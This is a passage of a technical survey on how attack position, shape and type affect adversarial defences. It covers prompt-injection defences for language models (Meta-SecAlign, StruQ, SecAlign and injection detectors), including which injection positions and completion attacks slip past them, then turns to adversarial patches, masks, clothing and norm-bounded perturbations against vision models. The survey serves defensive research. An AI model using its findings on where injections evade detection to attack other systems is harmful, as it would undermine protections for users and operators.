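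There is no attack here, and the model hasn't opened any outside document yet. Chen and colleagues explain that the model replies with nothing because it has learned to ignore any instruction in the final sentence of the last message. A typical training input had a user message followed by data that ended with an injection. In the AgentDojo task, a system message full of instructions comes first and the user's request comes last. A model that relies on message order instead of message labels would therefore ignore Emma Johnson's request, because it is in the position where injections appeared during training.

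Putting some injections at the start of the data breaks this pattern. The last sentence is then often harmless, so position becomes a less reliable sign of an injection, while the label on the data part remains a perfectly reliable sign. The training injections still appear only at the two ends of the data, but that seems to be enough variety to make the label easier to learn than position.

### Where the benchmarks place their injections

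A test can reveal a location gap only if its attacks appear at different places. The Meta-SecAlign evaluation put injections at the beginning and end of the data for SEP and AlpacaFarm, both sets of single instructions. These are the same positions as in its training set. TaskTracker, with about 31,000 examples, specifies a position for each injection. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the injection appears in a tool's output.

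The main AgentDojo and InjecAgent runs also repeated the user's request after the tool output, a common defence known as sandwich prompting. The input therefore ended with the user's own instruction, which is the worst arrangement for a model that ignores whatever comes last. The repetition may have lowered the end-only copy's score of 15.5%, although in the Emma Johnson example the failure occurs before any tool output arrives. Without the repetition, Meta-SecAlign completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks and had an attack success rate of 2.3%, compared with 62.9% and 23.0% for the undefended model. That comparison doesn't include an end-only copy, so it doesn't show how much the repetition affected that copy's score.

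Chen and colleagues also tested the finished model on injections in the middle of documents. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to insert two to ten paraphrases of a command to print the word "Hacked" into each of about 11,000 news articles, worded to fit the surrounding text. The attack succeeded 52.9% of the time against the undefended model and 0.0% against Meta-SecAlign. This is good evidence that resistance learned from injections at the start and end carries over to the middle, at least for a simple command. The model also resisted many attacks that were absent from its training, including in new domains, but not the strongest adaptive attacks.

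Training improved the model's ability to treat a command in the data as text to work on. The team put 804 commands in the data and asked for a clearer rewording of each. The undefended model reworded 19.8% of them correctly, and Meta-SecAlign reworded 78.9%. If Meta-SecAlign had simply learned to skip anything that sounds like a command, it would have done worse than the undefended model.

Meta-SecAlign completes more AgentDojo tasks than the undefended model, 84.5% against 59.8%, which is harder to explain because defence training normally reduces usefulness or leaves it unchanged. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a tool call that the software could run, or kept restarting the same calls. Both problems went away after training. Chen and colleagues don't know why, because Meta has not published how it trained the original model.

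The effect seems specific to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same recipe reduced AgentDojo completion by 1.0 to 2.1 points on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-4-Scout. The 44.3-point drop from the undefended model probably gives a better general estimate of the performance lost to end-only training than the 69-point difference between the two trained copies does.

The position used in testing also matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that testing optimised jailbreak text at a single position understates how often it succeeds.

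### Two harmless questions in one prompt

If a model has learned to distrust later instructions, it should also have trouble with prompts that contain two ordinary requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this by joining two unrelated exam questions, neither of which contained anything resembling an attack. They used Llama-3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, and took most of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

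The next table gives their MMLU results in per cent. A question counts as unanswered if the evaluators couldn't extract a valid answer from the output, so this category includes empty and badly formatted replies as well as explicit refusals.

| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
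| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral, original | 2.7 | 2.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 29.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

The StruQ version of Llama-3 left 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones unanswered. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same model left 14% of first questions and 66% of second ones unanswered. Most of the lost accuracy comes from these missing answers. When the four trained models did answer a second MMLU question, they were right about 37% to 51% of the time, compared with 31% to 64% for first questions.

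According to the main text, Li and colleagues tested all models on both single and joined questions, but according to an appendix, the figures for the original models come from single questions. If the appendix is right, the longer prompt could explain part of the difference between the original and trained models. Comparing the first and second questions within one trained model avoids this problem.

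#### Did the training ask for this?

A defender could object that these models are doing what they were trained to do, since StruQ and SecAlign reward a model for answering one instruction and ignoring a later one. Whether this objection holds depends on the prompt layout, which Li and colleagues varied between the two models.

For Llama-3, the system message instructs the model to answer both questions. The first question is in the user part, but the second is in the input part, which these defences treat as untrusted. The objection is strong here because moving a question from first to second place also moved it from a trusted part to an untrusted one, so the figure of 90% doesn't isolate position. Still, the trusted message did instruct the model to answer both, and a good defence should let the model use data as its instructions require. The Python example from SecAlign requires this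 too, since the task description is in the data and the model has to act on it.

The Mistral layout removes that complication because it puts both questions in a single instruction block, after a request to answer both, and labels no part of the prompt as data. The unanswered rate still rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign. These figures are better evidence of position bias than the Llama-3 figures, even though the Llama-3 result is more dramatic for StruQ.

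Even so, the prompt format may explain why Mistral relied on the order of the instructions. In the format that Chen and colleagues used for SecAlign on Mistral-7B-Instruct, only a single space separates the instruction from the data. If Li and colleagues trained their models in the same format, a training example looked like one continuous block of text in which the model should answer the first instruction and ignore the one at the end. Order was then one of the few clues available, and training would have rewarded the model for using it only because the format didn't mark where the data began. Whatever the cause, the model may still ignore the second question when a user asks two.

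Li and colleagues explain the general cause using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If a prompt's surface features carry much more information about the training label than its intent does, a model can reach a low training loss without using intent. They suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, so that the surface feature no longer predicts the label. Meta-SecAlign varies the injection position, which addresses the same weakness by adding attacks that lack the usual feature. Li and colleagues did not test a model trained that way, so it isn't known whether it would answer both questions.

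#### Five questions

A prompt with only two questions can't show which rule a model has learned, because the second question is both the last one and the first one after the opening. Li and colleagues also built 173 prompts with five MMLU questions each and used them to compare the original Mistral with its StruQ version. The original model responded at a steady rate across all five positions. The StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on, and its accuracy fell further with each position.

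The result fits a rule in which the StruQ model answers the first instruction and ignores everything after it. If the model had learned to ignore only the last instruction, it should also have answered the second, third and fourth questions. Li and colleagues think that once something has triggered a rejection, the model becomes increasingly likely to reject later text.

Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned to stop after one answer, since every response in StruQ's training set answers a single instruction and then ends. Li and colleagues found that defence training made outputs much shorter, which fits both explanations. Fine-tuning a model on the same examples without the injections would help to separate them. If that model also stopped after the first answer, the injections would not be the cause.

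### Detectors trained at one position

Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use a separate detector to check documents before they reach the model. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team led by Yulin Chen, examines how the position of an injection affects such detectors. The team inserted instructions into passages from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions, and trained detectors to tell these passages from clean ones. In one experiment, they trained each detector on injections at only one position, either the head, middle or tail of a passage, and then tested it on all three.

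Each detector worked well on injections at the position it was trained on and much worse on those elsewhere. The drop was largest for detectors trained on injections at the head or tail. Training on injections in the middle transferred better, but not well enough for the team to recommend it alone.

Chen and colleagues do not explain the advantage of the middle, but a plausible explanation is that injections there have no fixed position. An injection at the head always starts at the document's first word, and one at the tail always ends at its last, so a detector can succeed by checking a fixed spot. The middle's distance from both ends varies between documents, which makes training there a mild form of training on random locations. The injection also has ordinary text on either side, so the detector has to learn to recognise a command that interrupts the passage, which is a more general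 skill.

The team trained its main detectors on examples of which 15% had an injection at the head, 30% in the middle and 15% at the tail, while 40% were clean. The table compares one of these detectors, based on the small language model Qwen2-0.5B, with two models that had no such training. The team prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge each document, and Prompt-Guard is a ready-made detector from Meta. The figures are the lowest detection rates (%) across five kinds of attack on SQuAD passages.

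| Detector | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.8 | 49.9 | 74.1 |
| Prompt-Guard | 73.2 | 97.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B trained on all three positions | 93.6 | 95.3 | 96.2 |

Varied training almost removed the differences between positions, even though it used only plain injections and the test also included completion attacks and other types. But a detector that handles new positions can evidently still fail on a new style of document. The Qwen2-0.5B detector raised false alarms on 27.3% of clean pages from TriviaQA, a second collection with messier web text, and on none from SQuAD.

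The same study tested a modified version of StruQ by position, training it on plain injections but not on completion attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this training reduced the success rate of completion attacks from 33.3% to 0.8% at the head, from 35.2% to 17.7% in the middle, and only from 75.8% to 75.3% at the tail.

Plain injections at the tail, by contrast, fell from 46.9% to 0.7%, so the failure there came from the unfamiliar kind of attack, not the position. A completion attack is probably most convincing at the tail because the model's response comes directly after it, as it would after a genuine new request. Testing completion attacks only at the head would have made the defence look effective against them.

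### Why the same mistake has different symptoms

A wrong assumption about the injection position makes detectors miss attacks, while its main effect on fine-tuned models is to make them less useful. Both results can come from treating position as a sign of an attack, a shortcut that makes a defence miss attacks at other positions and block legitimate text at the expected one. Which error appears depends on the defence's input and what other clues it has.

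A detector receives only the document. If all the injections in its training data were at the start, it treats an instruction at the end much like a clean passage and misses the attack, since no label in the text marks the instruction as injected. Position rarely causes false positives, because few ordinary documents open with a command and the detector never receives the user's own instructions.

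A fine-tuned model reads the whole conversation, including the instructions it should follow and, if the format is properly marked, the label on the data part. During end-only training, every injection has this label and comes at the end, so the model can come to rely on both cues. An injection moved to the start of the data still has the label, and the model still ignores it. A user's request at the end of the input doesn't have the label, but the model may ignore it too because it is where injections appeared in training. This would explain why the end-only copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct kept attack success on SEP to 4.0% but completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has looked inside these models to see which cues they use.

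Detectors and fine-tuned models therefore need different tests. Moving the attack is the natural test for a detector, but it can miss the fault in a fine-tuned model entirely. For a fine-tuned model, the evaluator should also put harmless instructions where the training injections were, preferably several in one prompt. An empty reply should count as a failure in this second test, even though it counts as a security success when the prompt contains an attack.

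Image classifiers trained on patches at a fixed location behave more like the detectors. No label marks a patch as untrusted, so the classifiers become vulnerable when the patch moves. They also lose little by ignoring a corner of background, whereas a language model that ignored the last lines of a prompt would often miss the user's request.

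## Physical attacks whose shape or extent was not in training

An attacker can also change the shape or size of a physical attack. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system might switch from patterned glasses to a patterned mask, and no defender can simulate every accessory in training. This creates a type gap, and the location usually changes too, because a mask covers a different part of the face from glasses. Training on simple rectangles protects well against some other shapes, but the protection often disappears when the attack covers much more of the object or when the attacker designs it against the defended model.

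### Rectangles in place of glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training on small changes to the whole image helps against attacks that someone could print and wear. On a network that distinguishes ten people's faces, they simulated an earlier attack that puts an adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture. The most robust model trained on whole-image changes was less than 40% accurate once the attack ran for enough steps. On unaltered photos, it was less than 70% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ordinary network.

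The training itself had worked. One of the whole-image models was still 73.6% accurate when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, while the ordinary network scored 0%. Wu and colleagues therefore blamed the mismatch between the training and test attacks.

Their alternative was to train on rectangles. They slid a plain grey rectangle across each image, kept the position that raised the loss most, and used gradient steps to fill the rectangle there with adversarial content. Rao and colleagues moved their patch while optimising its content, whereas this method chooses the location first. That saves a lot of computation, but the position where a grey rectangle raises the loss most isn't necessarily where an adversarial one would.

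A faster version adds up the squared gradients of the loss inside each possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions with the highest totals.

The rectangles covered about 10% of each face photo and 5% of each traffic sign. On 40 stop signs with simulated stickers, after 1,000 attack steps, the ordinary network was 25% accurate, the best model trained on whole-image changes was 42.5% accurate, and the best model trained on rectangles was 90.5% accurate. This last model was the most accurate of 16 that combined different rectangle shapes, search methods and numbers of training steps. Their accuracy ranged from 71% to 90.5%, so a defender who couldn't compare them on the real attack should expect somewhat less than 90.5%. The 90.5% model's accuracy on clean signs of all kinds fell to 92.5%, from 98.7% before.

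#### Why the substitution worked

Neither attack was in the perturbation set used for training, because an eyeglass frame is not a rectangle and the stop-sign attack uses several separate stickers.

Wu and colleagues argued that such attacks all cover part of the object with strong content and must stay small to avoid suspicion, which limits their area but not their shape or location. A network that can classify an image when a rectangle covers its most important region has to use the rest of the image, and this should help against coverings of any shape. In their examples, the search often put rectangles over the eyes or upper lip, so training also covered the area where glasses go. The glasses frames were also smaller than the rectangles.

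The rectangle's proportions mattered little on faces, where 100 × 50 and 70 × 70 pixels gave similar results against the glasses. But on traffic signs, a square worked clearly better than a long rectangle.

#### How much larger the attack can be

The same work also tests patches of different sizes. The attacker designs one square patch to make many different faces look like a chosen person, and places it at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent for patches covering up to a quarter of the picture.

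| Trained on | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Whole-image changes | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Rectangles, 100 × 50 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Rectangles, 70 × 70 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Training on rectangles that covered 10% of the picture gave almost complete protection against patches covering up to 15%. At 25%, accuracy was only 24% to 44%, but a patch that large can also hide much of the face, so some of these errors might occur even with a blank patch. The size at which protection ends is uncertain, because a 70 × 70 model trained with the faster search was still 92.2% accurate at 20%.

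These figures are also for a universal patch, which is a fairly weak attack. Even so, the network trained on whole-image changes did worse than an undefended one against patches covering 5% or 10% of the image.

### The same defence against face masks

*FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), tested rectangle training on more networks and more accessories. The team retrained five face recognition systems on rectangles, each of which had to recognise 100 people. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. The attacks were eyeglass frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks that covered about 20% of the picture, and a face mask printed with a 16 × 8 grid of coloured blocks. Without the defence, each attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every system.

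After retraining, VGGFace, the type of network that Wu and colleagues had used, was more than 70% accurate against both glasses and stickers, so the original result held up. But attacks using face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on VGGFace and three of the other four systems.

The mask attack sets only 128 colours, while the other two set every pixel separately, so a more flexible pattern can't explain its success. It more likely succeeds because a mask covers most of the lower face in one piece. Another of the team's experiments, on undefended networks, supports this. When 20 people had to share one pattern, masks still succeeded 56% to 91% of the time, while glasses and stickers succeeded at most 23% of the time on every network except FaceNet. A pattern that works on so many faces probably works partly by hiding the nose and mouth.

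The FaceNet results don't fit this explanation well. Rectangle training reduced the success rate of mask attacks on FaceNet from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers, the reverse of what happened with VGGFace. Tong and colleagues concluded that the defence's effect depends heavily on both the attack and the network. A defender therefore can't assume that robustness to one accessory will carry over to another accessory or another network.

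### From patches to whole outfits

The change in area is even larger for attacks on object detectors, which find the objects in an image and draw a box around each. To make a detector miss a person, early attacks used a printed patch that the person held up. Later ones cover the person's whole outfit with an adversarial pattern, which works from more viewing angles.

*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), is a training method meant to handle both patches and clothing without simulating any clothing. For each training image it does the following:

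1. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position near the centre of its box.
2. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and measures how strongly the loss responds to the pixels in each.
3. It keeps the 32 squares with the strongest response and leaves the image under the others unpatched.
4. It adds a faint perturbation to the whole image.

The altered image is

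x′ = x + mp + g

where x is the original image, m is the mask that marks the selected squares, p is the patch perturbation and g is the faint one. Training limits p to 64 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and g to 4. The patch is therefore strong but doesn't replace the original pixels completely, as a real sticker would.

Random placement stops the detector from using the patch to work out where the object's box should be, which it could do if the patch always had the same position relative to the box. The faint perturbation is included because a real attack could appear anywhere, and g ensures that training alters every region at least slightly.

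Choosing squares by gradient also keeps the computation manageable. Li and colleagues calculated that repeating Rao and colleagues' location search for each object would take n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network for n objects, k attack steps and t candidate positions. With 10 objects, 25 steps and 4 candidates, that is 1,250 passes. PBCAT needs one, because it computes the gradients for the attack and for the model's weights together and carries the perturbations over from one update to the next. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for whole-image training alone.

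#### Results on adversarial clothing

The main tests measured how well Faster R-CNN, a common detector, found people. They used average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A perfect detector scores 100%.

The two clothing attacks are AdvTexture, which repeats a pattern across the outfit, and AdvCaT, which makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage. For both, the attacker optimised the clothing against the defended detector. The table gives results, in per cent, for PBCAT and for versions that lack some of its parts.

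| Training | Held patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image perturbation only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patch and whole-image perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the small squares, with whole-image perturbation | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scored 60.2% against AdvTexture and 56.4% against AdvCaT. Its AdvTexture score is 29.7 points above that of whole-image training, the best earlier defence. The ablation tests list 63.3% for the same method and attack, with no explanation for the difference. On clean images, PBCAT lost less than a point on one dataset and gained about six on the other.

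Adversarial clothes cover most of the body, a much larger area than the patches used in training. By the method's formula, a training patch covers 16% of a square box, or 20% of a box twice as tall as it is wide, and PBCAT alters only half of that area.

Training on patches alone gave no protection against clothing, and on held patches the resulting detector scored slightly below the undefended one. Adding the faint whole-image perturbation helped greatly, but it can't explain all of the improvement. A detector trained on that perturbation alone scored 30.5% and 39.6% on the two kinds of clothing, and combining it with an ordinary square patch reduced those scores to 24.9% and 19.5%. The comparison is rough because the whole-image model came from an earlier project with a similar training recipe. Still, most of the improvement on clothing seems to come from breaking up the patch and choosing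 the pieces by gradient. Scattered pieces may imitate a pattern spread over a whole outfit better than a single compact square does.

Training with bigger patches didn't work. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's edge length cut the AdvTexture score from 50.8% to 24.6% and the held-patch score from 78.3% to 63.4%. Doubling the edge quadruples the area, so the patch covers 64% of a square box. Li and colleagues suspect that such patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from, or that the model lacks the capacity to resist them.

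#### How far the result extends

The method is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the squares instead of 50% reduced the AdvTexture score to 19.0%, and keeping 30% reduced it to 43.7%. Treating every pixel as its own square gave 20.4%. The published settings scored highest of those tested on AdvTexture, so the clothing influenced the evaluation of the design even though it was not used in training. A new clothing attack might be more effective than these two.

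Results on other detectors were also uneven. With FCOS, PBCAT scored 55.1% against AdvTexture but 26.0% against AdvCaT. With DN-DETR, which is based on a transformer, it scored 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. PBCAT beat whole-image training in each of these comparisons, but neither detector resisted both kinds of clothing well. Robustness to a given unfamiliar attack depends partly on the model, as it did with the face recognition systems.

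The team also ran the Faster R-CNN version on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, and it detected the people in most frames. The clothes came from the earlier attack studies, so they weren't designed to fool PBCAT.

### Clothes designed against the defence

The difference between old adversarial clothes and clothes made for the defended detector can be very large. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences for Faster R-CNN, not including PBCAT. Only one used adversarial training, and it trained on faint whole-image changes, as in the whole-image row of the PBCAT table. Most of the others were filters that detect and suppress suspicious regions in the image or in the detector's internal features.

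In simulation, the adversarially trained detector had an average precision of 62.7% on clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, but 6.0% on clothes designed to fool the trained detector itself. Zhang and colleagues then had the clothes made and filmed two people turning around in them. The clothes designed for the undefended detector hid the wearer from the trained detector in 5.5% of frames, compared with 76.6% for the clothes designed for the trained detector.

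The team optimised one further outfit against three models at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and one with a feature filter. The outfit hid its wearer in at least 64.8% of frames under each of the nine defences, seven of which were not used to design it. From the front, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against all nine.

Two of the filters, SAC and NAPGuard, had exactly the same failure rates as the undefended detector on all four outfits. Both look for a patch and then remove it, so they probably never detected the clothing as a patch. The trained detector, by contrast, resisted clothing it had never encountered, at least until the attacker took that detector into account.

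The detector that scored 6.0% in simulation came from the same earlier project as one that scored 30.5% and 39.6% in the PBCAT tests against clothing optimised for it. Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pattern look like camouflage and optimised each point of the texture separately, which probably made their attack stronger, though the image sizes also differed. PBCAT's scores of 60.2% and 56.4% may therefore also drop against the newer attack.

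#### Filters with more varied training

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Nearly all were input filters or certified defences, so the comparison provides little evidence about adversarial training. But it includes a useful test of whether variety in training helps against unfamiliar patches.

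The team collected 94 kinds of patch, retrained three of the defences on part of the collection, and tested them on two clothing patches that were not in it. SAC and NAPGuard learn to find patches and remove them from the image. Ad-YOLO learns to detect patches. It is the closest of the three to adversarial training because its developers alternated between improving the patch and improving the model. The table gives the average precision for detecting people as a percentage.

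| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

More variety clearly helped the two filters that remove patches, especially SAC. Ad-YOLO gained much less on AdvCloak. But the attackers had made these patches against ordinary detectors, without considering the filters. Zheng and colleagues separately tested adaptive attacks and found SAC easy to bypass. Its 71.3% therefore measures how well it recognises unfamiliar patches that were not designed to evade it.

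The comparison also found that larger patches were easier to locate but harder to defend against, because even correctly removing a large patch leaves a large hole in the image of the person. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar limit with a filter that doesn't depend on patch size. It raised average precision from 37.3% to over 53% for a standard patch, but gave no benefit when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker knew about the filter.

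A filter can also complement adversarial training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, separate an image into fine and coarse detail, blur the regions where the detail is unusually strong, and pass the result to an adversarially trained detector. An attacker who keeps the pattern weak enough to avoid the filter faces a detector trained on weak perturbations. Against attacks designed for the combination, they report an average precision 21.73 points higher than that of earlier defences. This gain was measured for the combination, so it isn't evidence that adversarial training alone generalises to clothing.

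### When only the pattern is new

A model can also fail on a patch of the same size and shape as the training patches if the pattern is new, so some of these failures may have little to do with shape or area.

*IPG*, by Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), introduces Incremental Patch Generation, a method meant to make training patches more varied. The usual method optimises each patch over all the available images. It took 49 hours to produce one patch, and it tends to produce similar patches each time. Incremental Patch Generation optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, then continues optimising it on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours. Their average attack success rate was slightly lower, at 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the usual method, but they affected the detector's internal features in more varied ways.

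The team then trained YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on images with 50 such patches. The success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But new patches generated with the same method against the trained detector succeeded 58.8% of the time, so nearly all the protection was specific to the patterns in training.

Lee and colleagues interpret the remaining 3.3 points as a significant improvement in robustness, which seems generous. The 16.2% figure may also be too favourable. The detector scored much higher on images with familiar patches than on clean images (75.5% against 46.8% on a strict version of average precision), so the test with familiar patches may have used images the detector was trained on.

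Rao and colleagues and PBCAT keep updating the attack as the model changes, while Lee and colleagues made their patches before training and pasted them into the training images. This is probably the important difference. A model can learn to recognise 50 fixed patterns without learning to resist patches found by a new search. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly a search gap, and adding more fixed patches may not close it.

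Detectors that only decide whether an image contains a patch have a similar problem. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) used ten patch designs and trained simple classifiers on features from existing image networks. The best combination of network and classifier was about 99% accurate when tested on the same design it was trained on. When training used one design and testing used the other nine, the best combination averaged 79.9% on one image collection and 76.9% on another.

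The ranking of the methods also changed. Features from VGG16, a convolutional network, worked best on familiar designs, while those from a vision transformer worked best on new ones. A defender who chose a detector by its score on familiar patches would therefore have picked the wrong one for new designs. The experiments did not involve adversarial training or an attacker who adapted to the detector, so 80% is probably optimistic against a determined opponent.

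### What the trained models survived

Changing the attack's shape weakened protection the least. Networks trained on rectangles resisted glasses and groups of stickers, provided the attack covered roughly as much of the image as the rectangles had. Protection also survived moderate increases in area, at least for patches shared between many faces. It held as these patches grew from 10% of the picture to 15%, and sometimes to 20%, but largely failed at 25%. It also failed against masks on four of five face recognition systems. PBCAT gave incomplete protection against a much larger increase, from partial patches to whole outfits, and how well it worked varied between detectors.

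The effect of placement is harder to judge, because none of these experiments changed only the attack's location. The successful methods all varied the location during training, either by searching the image or by placing patches at random and selecting the most sensitive parts. Training had therefore probably covered the regions where the glasses and stickers appeared. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that varying the location helps, but they don't measure how much of the protection came from it.

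The defences were least reliable against an attacker who knew the model and searched for a new pattern. The whole-image detector fell from 62.7% to 6.0% when the clothing was redesigned to fool it, even though the clothing covered the same area and part of the body. A test that reuses old glasses, patches or clothes can therefore make a defence look as if it generalises to new shapes when it only resists the old patterns.

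## Whole-image and text perturbations of types not seen in training

Stickers, masks and clothing strongly change one area of an image, whereas the most studied attacks change the whole image, often too faintly for a person to notice. These attacks have no location to vary, so training on one type and testing on another measures more directly how much protection is lost when the type of attack changes. Some protection usually carries over, but heavy training against one type can reduce protection against others.

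### Four limits on a perturbation

A norm is a measure of the size of a perturbation. Take an image of four grey pixels, and suppose the attacker brightens one by 0.3, darkens another by 0.1 and leaves the other two alone. The four common norms give this change different sizes:

- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.3.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32.
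- L1 is the sum of the changes without their signs, 0.4.
- L0 is the number of values changed, 2.

A threat model usually limits one measure of a perturbation's size. Mądry and colleagues' small per-pixel changes and PBCAT's faint whole-image perturbation both have an L-infinity limit. The attack that changes any 20 pixels has an L0 limit, which caps the number of pixels changed.

A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and common limits on perturbations are 8/255 in L-infinity and 128/255 in L2. Changing every value by 8/255 is within the L-infinity limit, but the change has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 128/255 meets the L2 limit but is 16 times the L-infinity limit. Training within either limit therefore leaves out many changes that the other allows.

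A linear model, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its values, shows why the resulting robustness can differ too. With an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker shifts every value by ε and moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With an L1 limit, the best attack puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight. With an L2 limit, the best attack moves the score by ε times the L2 norm of the weights. The table compares a model with a single weight of 1 to a model with 100 weights of 0.1.

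| Attacker's limit | Score change, one weight of 1 | Score change, 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε | 10ε |
| L2 | ε | ε |
| L1 | ε | 0.1ε |

Training against L-infinity attacks favours the first model, and training against L1 attacks favours the second. A similar conflict arises in neural networks, although they aren't linear.

The size of the perturbation limit also matters. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that one model can be more robust than another at a small limit and less robust at a larger one. When they changed the L2 limit from its standard value on CIFAR10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

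### Early tests on unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, one of the first broad tests of the type gap. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photos and let the defender use L-infinity and L2 attacks. Of the six other attacks used in the test, one was an L1 attack, one warped the image (Elastic), and one altered it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The other three added fog, snow or striped Gabor noise, and the attacker optimised details such as the direction of the snowflakes.

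Raw accuracy would make a weak attack look like a strong defence. The team therefore scored each model against each attack as

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the model resists an attack about as well as models trained on that attack. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by these scores. The training limits are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

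| Trained on | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean of six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

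Training against small L-infinity changes tripled the held-out score, so a good deal of protection carried over. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but reduced the held-out score by almost five. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have missed this drop. Part of it may come from lower accuracy on clean images, but the L2 model had similar clean accuracy and a much higher held-out score.

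L2 training helped substantially against every held-out attack except fog, even warping, snow and Gabor noise, which hardly resemble L2 perturbations. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points. Kang and colleagues also found that robustness can seem to transfer until the attack gets stronger. A network trained on L2 perturbations appeared to resist mild warping well but failed against stronger warping.

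A model can gain some held-out robustness without training on attacks. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image distortions, raised a ResNet-50's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. L2 training reached a much higher score, 50.7, but lowered clean accuracy.

*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes a later, larger version of the benchmark with eighteen new attacks, and reports a range of defence strategies that improve robustness to them.

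MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues (2023), tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including norm-bounded attacks, spatial distortions and colour changes. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks. The average matters if attacks come in a fixed mixture, but the worst case is the better guide when the attacker can choose which attack to use.

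### Training on several attacks

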